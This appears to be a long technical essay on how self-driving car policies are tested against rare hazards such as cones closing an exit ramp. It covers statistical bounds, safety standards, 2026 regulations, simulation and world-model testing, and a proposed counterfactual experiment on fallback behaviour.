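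Crash records don't fill this gap. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces entries from NHTSA's record of a Waymo crash on a freeway, including the road type, weather, injury severity, software generation and whether the car was within its operational design domain. It was, so leaving that domain could not have triggered an engineered fallback. None of these entries identifies what the car detected or why it chose its path. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything may produce no crash record.

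Companies also seldom disclose how often a cause appeared in their training data. Waymo's policy may have been trained on thousands of lane closures and still failed to generalise to a few arrangements, or its training data may have included too few lane closures of any kind. Either explanation would fit the same public record of cars driving between cones.

Waymo could narrow this down by making counterfactual pairs from the 18 May recordings, with and without the cones. If the car slowed or hesitated only when the cones were there, it had detected them and something else outweighed them. Publishing the result with the number of similar closures in the training data would provide direct evidence from the recall about a rare cause.

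## How much of the long tail remains untested

Waymo can test its next software release against the closures that its cars drove into in 2026, but not against a hazard that none of its cars has met. The risk from unseen causes can still be estimated, because a record of past driving contains some information about hazards that the cars have not yet met.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a policy passes n closed ramps without entering any of them. If its true chance of failing at each ramp is p, and the ramps are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 clean passes, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1%.

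Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of existing traffic. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

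In 2016, driving these distances looked unachievable. The shortest now looks achievable, since Waymo's fleet had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. But the formula assumes that neither the car nor the roads change over those miles.

Software updates violate the first assumption. In the Center for Auto Safety's podcast episode *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, considers a fleet that has driven 300 million miles with no deaths. He says the company might have been lucky, and a change made yesterday might have left the cars a tenth as safe as a human driver. On the strictest view, the count restarts with every release. A fleet that drives eight million miles on each release without a death could then show only that its death rate is below 37.5 per 100 million miles, about 34 times the human rate.

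That view is too strict for an update that only changes the passenger's screen, but it is hard to know which behaviour an update has left unchanged. Waymo's school-bus fault began with a release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and people testing that change might not have thought to check how the cars behaved around school buses.

Driving conditions also change as contractors adopt new barriers and companies start operating in new cities, in snow and on freeways. Millions of miles without an incident on city streets are weak evidence that a policy can handle a freeway exit.

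An average over all miles also hides individual causes. If a fleet meets a ramp closed by some unusual barrier once in ten million miles, it would meet about 27 such ramps in 275 million miles. Even if it handled all 27 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate at these ramps would still be about 11%.

The rule of three also applies to training data. If a type of barrier appears in none of ten million independent clips, its frequency is probably below three in ten million. That is negligible for one type of barrier, but thousands of other causes may also be missing, and their combined frequency could be significant.

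### The share of causes still unseen

In 1953, I. J. Good published a way to estimate the share of future events that will be of types not yet seen, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a fleet logs 10,000 hazard events, engineers sort them by type of critical cause, and 400 turn out to be the only example of their type. If we treat any one event as the next to occur after the other 9,999, its type would be new only if it was the sole example. That is true of 400 events in 10,000, so about 4% of future events should be of types not yet seen.

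If type i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of types seen exactly once in n events is Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The probability that the nth event is of a new type is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the first sum divided by n. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is therefore the number of types seen once divided by the number of events.

Estimating risk from the 4% figure also requires the rate of hazard events and the share of unseen types that the policy mishandles. If the fleet meets one hazard event per 1,000 miles, it meets an unseen type every 25,000 miles. If the policy mishandles one in ten of those, it fails once every 250,000 miles, or 400 times in 100 million miles. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, according to Kalra and Paddock, but many of the policy's failures would not cause a crash.

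The estimate is sensitive to how finely the engineers define a type. The table uses invented counts for one log of 10,000 events.

| A typical type in the log | Events that are the only one of their type | Estimated share of future events of unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 5 | 0.05% |
| Cones across an exit ramp | 400 | 4% |
| Nine cones across an exit ramp, at night, in rain | 6,000 | 60% |

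All three estimates are correct under their own definitions. For safety, a useful definition groups examples so that success on one predicts success on the others, and the right grouping depends on the policy. "Roadworks" is too coarse a type for PlanT 2.0, the simulated planner that failed at a construction site once the cones were removed. It may drive the same way with eight cones as with nine, and counterfactual pairs could test this.

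A log that records only hard braking and calls for remote help has no entry for a car that drives smoothly into a closed ramp. If several cars with the same software meet the same closure on one night, the log contains several examples of a type that occurred only once, which lowers the estimate of how much remains untested. Engineers should count the closure once, however many cars meet it that night.

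### Why fixing each surprise may barely help

Koopman (2018), in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, warned that improving a driverless car by driving it, recording its failures and fixing each one may not work if surprises have a heavy tail (another name for the long tail). *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a severe crash to a lottery win in reverse, because it is improbable on any one mile but too important to ignore.

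Two imaginary fleets show how the number of types of surprise affects how much remains untested. Each fleet meets a surprise once per 1,000 miles. The first fleet's surprises are of 100 types, each occurring once per 100,000 miles, while the second's are of 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After a million miles, each fleet has met about 1,000 surprises, and its developers fix every type it has met. The first fleet has met each type about ten times, so almost no surprises remain. The second has met only about 995 of its 100,000 types, so surprises still occur at 99% of the original rate.

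The Good-Turing estimate would distinguish the two fleets before anyone spent money on fixes, because the first fleet's log would contain almost no types seen only once, while the second's would contain about 990.

The second result depends on each fix repairing only its own type. If the 100,000 types fall into 1,000 equal groups, and fixing one member repairs the whole group, the same million miles cut the surprise rate by 63% instead of 1%. Koopman expected some help from generalising observed events into classes of unusual situation. Experiments with learned policies gave mixed results. Zhong and colleagues' retrained version of SimLingo stopped at fully blocked roads, which were absent from its training routes. However, Luo and colleagues' training on hidden pedestrians did little to improve how the policy handled stop signs.

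The argument also assumes that the rare events matter. A hundred thousand kinds of roadside sculpture would form a heavy tail, but none would require a response. The argument is stronger if new types of event appear as fast as engineers fix the old ones, or if the fixes introduce faults.

Public fleet data cannot settle whether real surprises are like the second fleet's. That would require the number of first-time surprises per million miles, tracked over several years, which public recall and crash records don't include. Bauranov (2026), in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, complains that the same accidents keep happening. One example is stopped school buses, with more than 20 incidents in a single school year. An extreme heavy tail would produce few repeats, so this record suggests trouble fixing known causes. That inference also depends on how a type is defined, because incidents with 20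 buses in 20 different road layouts could count as one type or 20.

Waymo's low injury-crash rate is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of the untested long tail. If its rate of injury crashes from all causes is 82% below the human rate, its rate from surprises can't exceed 18% of the human rate. This bound applies only to the places where Waymo has chosen to drive, and it doesn't cover deaths, which are too few to measure well.

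### Combinations, and factors nobody listed

Testers can list the factors that make up a scene and test their combinations, rather than wait for surprises. For example, six factors (light, weather, road surface, traffic ahead, route instruction and obstacle) with five levels each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Testing them all would take a lot of simulator time and would be impossible on a track.

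One or two factors are enough to trigger many software faults, so testers often settle for covering every pair of values. Six factors with five values each form 15 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 375 combinations in total. Each test covers 15 of them, one for each pair of factors, and a well-chosen set of 25 tests covers all 375.

Those 25 tests can miss faults that require a combination of three factors. They include only 500 of the 2,500 possible combinations of three values, or 20%. The car-following policy described earlier, which passes the closed ramp because the car ahead does, fails only if cones block the exit, the route uses the exit and no car is ahead. The 25 tests could include every pair of these conditions without including all three together.

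Testers cannot cover a cause missing from their list of factors, however many combinations they run. None of the six factors includes a person directing traffic, so testers could run all 15,625 scenes and report complete coverage of both combinations and pairs without ever including a police officer. Adding the officer as one of five levels in a seventh factor would raise the totals to 78,125 combinations and 525 pairs, and the original scenes would then cover only 20% of the combinations.

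Official lists omit some rare cases. The European Commission's 2022 regulation includes an example table of things a car may meet. The table has pedestrians crossing the road or walking beside it, but none directing traffic. It includes stop, speed-limit and school-zone signs, but no notice of a closed ramp. The regulation's minimum scenario for leaving a motorway requires the car to move into the exit lane without undue delay, and does not cover an exit with cones across it.

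The table only gives examples, and manufacturers must generate further scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations. They can use expert knowledge of hazards or recorded data, and they should also test values beyond those already observed. The French transport ministry's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) treats feedback from vehicles in service as another source of scenarios. This feedback can add the officer to the list only after a car has encountered one and someone has noticed.

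### Known and unknown hazards in the standards

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when no part has broken. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers have to address known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car drives. They also have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios so they can treat them the same way. The company then has to argue that the risk left in both groups is acceptably low.

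A closed ramp becomes a known scenario when an analyst thinks of it or a car encounters one, but it remains hazardous until the remedy works. Freeway closures were known and still hazardous for Waymo in November 2026, so searching for unknown scenarios would not have been enough to deal with them. The standard provides a process for addressing unknown scenarios but no universal figure. A Good-Turing estimate could help show how large the unknown group still is, provided the company justifies how it defines a scenario type.

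UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, a structured argument that connects safety claims to evidence. Koopman led work on the first draft. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes, and a company must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It also requires an independent assessment, but it sets no test mileage or pass mark.

It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show that part of the safety argument is false. If a company claims in its safety case that a car enters at most one in 10,000 closed lanes, two entries in the first 200 closures would be strong evidence against the claim, and the company should revise the argument along with the software. Monitoring these indicators addresses unseen causes better than a test passed once before launch, but it finds many of them by letting cars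 encounter them on public roads.

### What regulators require in late 2026

Regulators have largely adopted the safety-case approach. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that a United Nations forum had approved the first global rules for automated driving. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith date the decision to 24 June in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The decision covered two closely matched texts with different legal effects.

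UN Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it, which are likely to include EU members, Japan and South Korea. It was not yet in force in early December. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gave those countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into national law.

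| Rules | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Established in June 2026, with no direct force in national law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, with amendments from 24 March 2026 |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Published on 30 July 2026; mandatory for new vehicle types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028 |
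| United States | No federal safety standard specific to automated driving; work on new voluntary guidance under way |

The two UN texts require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a manufacturer must demonstrate this with a safety case, a safety management system and evidence from simulation, tracks and roads. Regulators audit whether its scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the rules rely more on these processes and on monitoring after launch than on fixed tests with pass marks.

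Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs lets companies choose how to demonstrate the careful-driver standard and treats no method as better than another. This flexibility suits the long tail, since every car would soon learn to pass any fixed list of tests, but it also leaves much to the manufacturer's judgement. Consumer Reports (2026) objected that comparison with a careful driver is insufficient without objective criteria, and that a safety case without independent evaluation could become a documentation exercise.

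Regulators can also run their own tests. A European Commission paper, *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), proposes that assessors choose scenarios taking into account the car's features, its intended operating conditions and the scenarios in the safety case. An assessor who relied only on the manufacturer's documents would miss the same scenarios the manufacturer missed.

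The EU regulation contains a rare numerical target, an indicative level of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for putting a system on the market, though manufacturers may use other measures. By the rule of three, a company would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this rate from driving alone. At 25 mph, that is 750 million miles. The regulation makes coverage thresholds for tests optional. The March 2026 amendments lifted the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking (Connected Automated Driving, *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment*, 2026).

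American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asked how the UN text might fit with American standards. Its separate project on voluntary guidance is open for comments until July 2027. The possible chapters listed on GlobalAutoRegs include work zones and interactions with emergency responders, which were the two settings of Waymo's November recalls.

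None of this is yet a separate set of rules for learned policies. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group examine end-to-end systems because their decisions are opaque, their behaviour is hard to reproduce and the cause of an accident is difficult to find. The first step in the proposal is to identify the issues, so any specific requirements will take some time.

Monitoring after launch can also miss failures. The European Commission tested possible warning indicators on 1,402 recorded crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Both measure how close the car is to something in front of it. A car that turns into an empty closed ramp may have nothing ahead for several seconds, so by both measures it would appear to be driving well.

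## Finding and building tests for rare causes

To test how a policy responds to closed ramps, engineers need many different closures and a measure of whether the cones affected the policy's output. They can search recordings of past drives, search a simulator, generate scenes with a video model, or edit real footage. Each source misses some causes, but together they could supply a direct test of generic fallback behaviour, which the published work still lacks.

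### Mining recorded drives

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built its public dataset of long-tail driving, which has 4,021 segments in 11 categories. For each category, the team wrote rules that select recordings using labels software has already added, such as detected objects and their movements. The construction rules, for example, select drives rerouted because roadworks had closed a road, and recordings of people in uniform directing traffic. The team also used Google's Gemini to search the recordings for particular unusual objects.

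In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the rules selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of these, which left about 0.03% of the total. This 0.03% covers all the categories together, so any single cause must be rarer.

The closure rule looks for changed routes, so it would find a driver who avoided the closed ramp but would probably miss a car that drove past the cones into it. The rules also depend on what the labelling software detected, so mining may work worst for the causes the software detects least reliably. No rule can find a cause that none of the cars encountered, and each recording supplies only half of a counterfactual pair.

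### Rating several paths

Distance from the recorded path is a poor measure of driving when several paths would be reasonable. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between this distance and driving scores in the CARLA simulator. Waymo instead had trained raters judge three different five-second paths for each scene. Each path starts with 10 points and loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

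The rater feedback score compares the policy's path with these three at three seconds and at five seconds. For a rated path with s points, the score at each time is

s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

where m is the larger of two ratios, the error along the road divided by its tolerance and the error across the road divided by its tolerance. At speeds above 11 m/s, the tolerances at five seconds are 7.2 metres along the road and 1.8 metres across it. A path within both tolerances gets all s points, and one at twice a tolerance gets a tenth of them. The best of the three scores counts at each time. The final score is the average of the two times, raised to 4 if it is lower.

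Suppose the best of the three paths stays on the motorway and has 10 points, and none of the three enters the closed ramp. A policy follows the best path for three seconds, then moves into the exit lane and is 3.6 metres to the side of that path at five seconds. It scores 10 at three seconds and 10 × 0.1^(2 − 1) = 1 at five seconds, an average of 5.5. A policy that stays in its lane but slows late, and is 14.4 metres behind at five seconds, also gets 5.5, so the score cannot distinguish the start of a dangerous turn from a mild delay.

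Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, asked annotators whether a policy's path added any danger absent from the expert's path in 151 scenes from the Waymo dataset. Even among the paths with the highest rater feedback scores, 40% added a danger. The planner Poutine had a smaller average distance error than the planner RAP (2.44 against 2.62), but it added a danger in 65% of scenes, compared with 51% for RAP. The researchers told the annotators to count every plausible future risk, so these figures are much higher than a crash rate would be.

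The moment chosen for a test also affects what the score measures. Waymo's labellers picked a frame in which the car had already begun to react, and the policy receives the car's motion over the previous four seconds. If the recorded car has started to brake, a policy can score well by continuing to brake, without detecting the reason for braking.

### Searching a simulator for failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system could fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied it to aircraft collision avoidance, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to cars. A search program controls everything in the simulation that would otherwise be random, such as how pedestrians accelerate and how much noise the sensors add. Reinforcement learning trains the program to cause collisions.

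In Koren and colleagues' version, a collision has a reward of 0, and a run that ends without one receives a penalty of at least 10,000. Each earlier step adds a penalty of log(1 + M), where M measures how unusual the chosen behaviour is. The collision with the highest reward is therefore one that requires little unusual behaviour. Koren and colleagues tested a car whose driving rules ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, and the search found collisions at a crossing that resulted from this rule.

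A search like this can change only the variables that engineers give it. Koren and colleagues' program could move pedestrians and add noise, but not place a cone. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method also tends to find unavoidable collisions and to repeat the same types of failure. They got more varied failures by building knowledge about driving into the search.

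*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) starts from near misses in simulated drives that ended without a failure. Small changes to the simulation turned many of them into failures. The method saves simulator time but, like other near-miss filters, could overlook a rare cause such as a closed ramp.

Lee also describes a search for situations where one system fails and another succeeds. Researchers could use it to compare two versions of a policy, one trained with closed ramps and one without, and find the scenes where the extra training matters.

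### From failures to failure rates

A search that produces 50 failures does not show how often they would happen on the road. Importance sampling can estimate this if engineers know how much more common they made each situation. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test. Over n tests, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

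Suppose cones close one exit in 10,000 on the road, and engineers close half the exits in the simulator. Over 1,000 simulated exits, the policy meets about 500 closed exits and enters 50 of them. Each failure has a weight of (1/10,000) ÷ (1/2) = 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, or one failure per 100,000 exits. If the simulator closed exits as rarely as they close on the road, the policy would have to pass about five million exits to produce 50 failures.

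The estimate is only as accurate as P. If closures are ten times as common as P implies, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. A cause that never appears in the test contributes nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

The best-known use of this idea in driving is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), in which Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre near the car under test. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of the task, causing as many crashes as possible, because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. Dense reinforcement learning succeeded by discarding the 99.3% of time steps that were not critical.

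In a two-lane motorway simulation, the trained traffic raised the crash rate about 20,000-fold, from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³ per test. After reweighting, the estimated rate matched the natural one. The method needed about 91,000 tests on average to reach the chosen precision, instead of 190 million, which is a reduction of about 2,100-fold. This reduction is smaller than the increase in crashes because the crashes have unequal weights, and the few with large weights make the estimate noisier.

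The researchers also tested a real car in virtual traffic on two tracks. Their method varied only the manoeuvres of other vehicles, so it could estimate the risk from a sudden cut-in but not from a closed ramp or an officer's signal.

A successor from the same group uses near misses as well as crashes to train the car itself. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports a 90% improvement in safety performance at the university's test facility. In simulated testing, near misses provide about a thousand times as many examples as crashes. Henry Liu, who directs the facility, describes a "seesaw problem", in which training fixes one fault, but another side of it or a completely new fault then appears. A test set for rare causes should therefore keep the old cases when engineers add new ones.

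### Generated worlds

A world model for driving generates the next camera images from earlier ones and the car's actions, so a policy can drive in closed loop through scenes that nobody recorded. Waymo (2026) built one on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and adapted it to produce lidar data as well. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and traffic, or describe a new scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. Its announcement gives no figures for how realistic the scenes are or how well results in them predict how a policy drives on real roads.

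A generator trained only on a company's driving logs can probably recombine things in those logs, such as cones and exit ramps, but it has no obvious source for a kind of barrier that never appears in them. *M4World* (2026) describes a generator trained on regular driving that learned to produce a truck hauling trees only after further training on a few real clips. The generator's users also gave it a description and a picture of the truck.

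Waymo says Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can produce situations that Waymo's cars never encountered. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which NVIDIA's general-purpose Cosmos model was trained further on more than 21,000 hours of driving. This broader training can plausibly teach the generator what an officer's uniform or an unfamiliar barrier looks like. But NVIDIA's Alpamayo policies also build on Cosmos models. If the policies' training data overlap with the generator's, a cause missing from the policies' training could also be missing from the generated tests.

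A model that recognises a hazard may also fail to predict what happens next. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) notes that almost every dangerous moment in driving logs ends safely, so world models trained on these logs reproduce safe endings. A dangerous path can then appear as safe as a cautious one. At the closed ramp, such a model might predict that a gap will open in the cones just as the car arrives. The paper's remedy is to add videos of real accidents to the training data.

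Precise control is another difficulty. OmniDreams builds each scene from a text prompt, a first image and a layout of lanes, signs, signals and boxes for road users. NVIDIA's description of the layout does not mention cones or hand gestures. An engineer would have to add them through the first image or through the text, which mainly sets conditions such as weather and lighting. These inputs may not be precise enough to test whether a policy notices that the last two metres of a ramp are open.

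Generated tests also don't reflect how often failures occur naturally. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a prompt determines which failures appear but not how often they occur. Engineers therefore have no P(x) for reweighting the tests. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) adds that searching for dangerous scenes can produce implausible ones, and that the field has no standard way to measure long-tail coverage or realism.

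*StressDream* (2026) searches inside a video model for a described event, such as a collision. After 20 search steps, its videos matched the descriptions better than the best of 40 random samples, but the comparison used only five examples. Someone still had to describe each event, so generated worlds are more useful for producing many versions of a known cause than for discovering an unknown one.

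### Editing one cause in a real scene

Editing a real scene can supply the missing half of a counterfactual pair. Luo and colleagues inserted pedestrians into reconstructed streets, and the KAIST researchers erased objects that a model had named. Both edits keep the real road, lighting and surrounding traffic.

An edited image may contain clues unrelated to the hazard. Inserted cones can look too sharp, and erased ones can leave a smear. If every hazard scene has inserted cones, a policy might respond to the sharp edges. Researchers can check this by adding cones to some open ramps and erasing them from some closed ones. If the policy responds to inserted cones but not to real ones, the editing is probably responsible.

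Besides cones, a real closure may also involve an arrow board, a parked works lorry or a line of brake lights. If researchers erase the cones but leave an "exit closed" sign, the car should still stay on the motorway, so the two scenes no longer form a counterfactual pair. They have to remove everything that would independently justify the same decision. Editing also can't reveal a cause that nobody has thought of, because someone has to choose what to add or remove.

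### A direct test of fallback

These methods could supply the scenes for a test that varies only how often a policy trains on one named cause. Luo and colleagues came close to such a test by using inserted hazards and paired controls, but they did not train matched models on different numbers of examples. *OpenLongTail* (2026) trained versions of Alpamayo-R1 on different mixtures of real and synthetic long-tail data and reported results for work zones separately. That comparison varies the source of the data rather than the number of examples of one cause.

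Cones across an exit ramp would be a suitable cause to test, because the right response is usually clear. Choosing a starting model is harder, because NVIDIA publishes Alpamayo's weights, training recipes, a simulator and 306,152 driving clips but keeps the much larger training set private. The released models may already have been trained on hundreds of closed ramps, so researchers should start with a general-purpose vision-language model and teach it to drive from public clips. "Zero examples" would then mean zero driving examples, since the model's web training data may still include text about closed roads.

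Suppose the training set has 300,000 clips, of which 6,000 show exit ramps. The researchers make four versions of the set, in which cones close 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 of those ramps. The other clips, the total number of ramps and the number of training steps stay the same. Each closure is different, and each has a label that names it, so that the labels are as frequent and as specific as the closures.

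Codevilla and colleagues found that results can vary with the random seed, so each of the four versions needs perhaps five training runs, or 20 in total. There may be fewer than 1,000 real examples. Examples with inserted cones could make up the shortfall in training, but the test should then include many real closures, so that a policy can't pass by recognising how inserted cones look.

### Measuring the fallback rate

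Each test pair contains a closed ramp and the same ramp without cones, with the same instruction to take the exit. The fallback rate is the share of hazard scenes in which the output matches the output for the scene without the hazard:

F = matching pairs ÷ all pairs

Researchers should calculate F separately for the stated cause, the action and the path.

| Output | What counts as a match |
|---|---|
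| Stated cause | The trace leaves out the closure and would fit the scene without cones equally well. |
| Action | The car makes the same manoeuvre in both scenes, such as taking the exit. |
| Path | The two paths differ by no more than repeated runs of the scene without cones usually do. |

The cones can change a policy's path without changing its action, for example by making it slow by 2 m/s on its way into the ramp. Repeated runs are needed for comparison because many policies choose partly at random. If 95% of repeated runs differ by less than 0.8 metres, a difference of 0.5 metres between the two scenes is no evidence that the cones had an effect.

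Suppose that in 200 pairs a policy takes the open exit every time. When the ramp is closed, it still takes the exit in 120 scenes, continues along the motorway in 60 and stops in its lane in 20. Its fallback rate for actions is 120 ÷ 200 = 60%, but it responds correctly in only 30% of the closed-ramp scenes, because stopping in a live lane is also wrong.

The fallback rate F can be misleading on its own. A policy that stops in every scene has an F of 100%, although it never enters a closed ramp. A policy that swerves away from the cones into a barrier has an F of 0%. Reporting the share of correct responses in each half of the pairs would reveal both problems.

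If rarity causes fallback, F should fall as the number of training examples rises. The three rates may fall at different numbers of examples. A model trained on 100 closures might name the cones in most scenes and still take the exit, which would suggest that its text improves with fewer examples than its driving does. If F is low with no examples, knowledge from pretraining is probably enough for this cause. If F is still high with 1,000 examples, the problem may lie in the images or the training method.

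### How many scenes are enough

If the policy never falls back in 60 varied scenes, the 95% upper bound on its true fallback rate is still 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%, close to the 5% given by the rule of three. If it falls back in six of the 60, the estimated rate is 10%, with an exact 95% interval of about 4% to 21%.

Comparing models requires more scenes. With 60 pairs, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a ten-point difference between two models could easily be due to chance. With 400 pairs, the margin is about five points. Testing every model on the same scenes also helps, because researchers can then count the scenes on which two models disagree.

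The scenes also have to differ in ramp, weather, barriers and traffic, and some should have no car ahead for the policy to follow.

### Controls

**Visibility.** A policy cannot respond to cones that its images don't show. Alpamayo-R1 can work with images 448 pixels wide. At that width, a cone 75 centimetres tall and 60 metres away is two or three pixels high in a camera with a 120-degree view, and about ten in a 30-degree telephoto view. Researchers should test each closure at several distances and ask people to find the cones in the same reduced images. They should count scenes separately when people can't find the cones.

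**Needless responses.** Each closure needs a third version in which the same cones line the edge of the ramp but leave it open. A policy that has learned to avoid every exit with cones would do well on the original pairs but fail this version. Training can easily produce this kind of false success, as it did with Luo and colleagues' model that braked everywhere. The researchers should also test another rare hazard whose training examples they left unchanged, such as an officer's signal. If fallback drops for that hazard too, the extra closures may have taught general caution.

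**Leakage.** Clips of one closure must not appear in both training and test data, even if different cars recorded them. Luo and colleagues kept all scenes from one source recording together when they split their data, but closures need a stricter rule because several recordings can show the same roadworks. The researchers should split the data by location and date, and include some closures recorded after the starting model's training ended.

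The version with zero examples needs the most careful check. If people watch a random half of the 6,000 ramp clips and find no closures, the other half could still contain four, since a random half would have a one in 16 chance of missing all four. Four is nearly half the number in the next version. Watching all 6,000 clips at 20 seconds each would take about 33 hours, which is little time for an experiment of this size.

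### Graders that reward fluent answers

Scoring thousands of traces by hand would be slow, so researchers will probably use a language model as the grader. If it gives each trace one overall mark for quality, it may score "The vehicle maintains a safe speed and keeps its lane, given the conditions ahead" above "cones shut exit, go on". The first trace is fluent, describes the right manoeuvre and contradicts nothing in the scene, but only the second names the cause.

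Sun and colleagues' results suggest that graders also accept unsafe plans too readily. The researchers asked models whether a planned path added a danger absent from the expert's path. ChatGPT 5.4-Mini recognised only 8% of the dangerous paths, and Qwen3.5 9B recognised 46%. A smaller Qwen model recognised all of them after training on human labels, but its published scores are consistent with a test of only 12 scenes. These graders judged paths, so their error rates may not apply to grading explanations.

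A stricter grader would answer separate yes-or-no questions about whether the trace mentions the cones, describes them as closing the exit and gives the closure as the reason for staying on the motorway. Researchers could also show the grader the trace with both versions of the scene, in random order, and ask which one it describes. If the trace were generic, the grader could only guess. If the model can mark the object its trace refers to, software can check the location without judging the prose. Bao and colleagues measure the distance from the point the model marks to the object's outline and adjust the tolerance to the object's size.

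Researchers should also test the grader on traces that people have already labelled, including fluent generic ones and clumsy specific ones. Suppose the grader wrongly accepts 20% of the generic traces as naming the cause and makes no other errors. A policy with a true fallback rate of 60% would then appear to have a rate of 48%. Researchers who know the error rate can recover the true figure by dividing 48% by 0.8. They should measure the error separately for each of the four versions, because models trained on more closures may write differently. If the grader wrongly accepts generic traces more often in one style than another, it could create a false trend across the versions.
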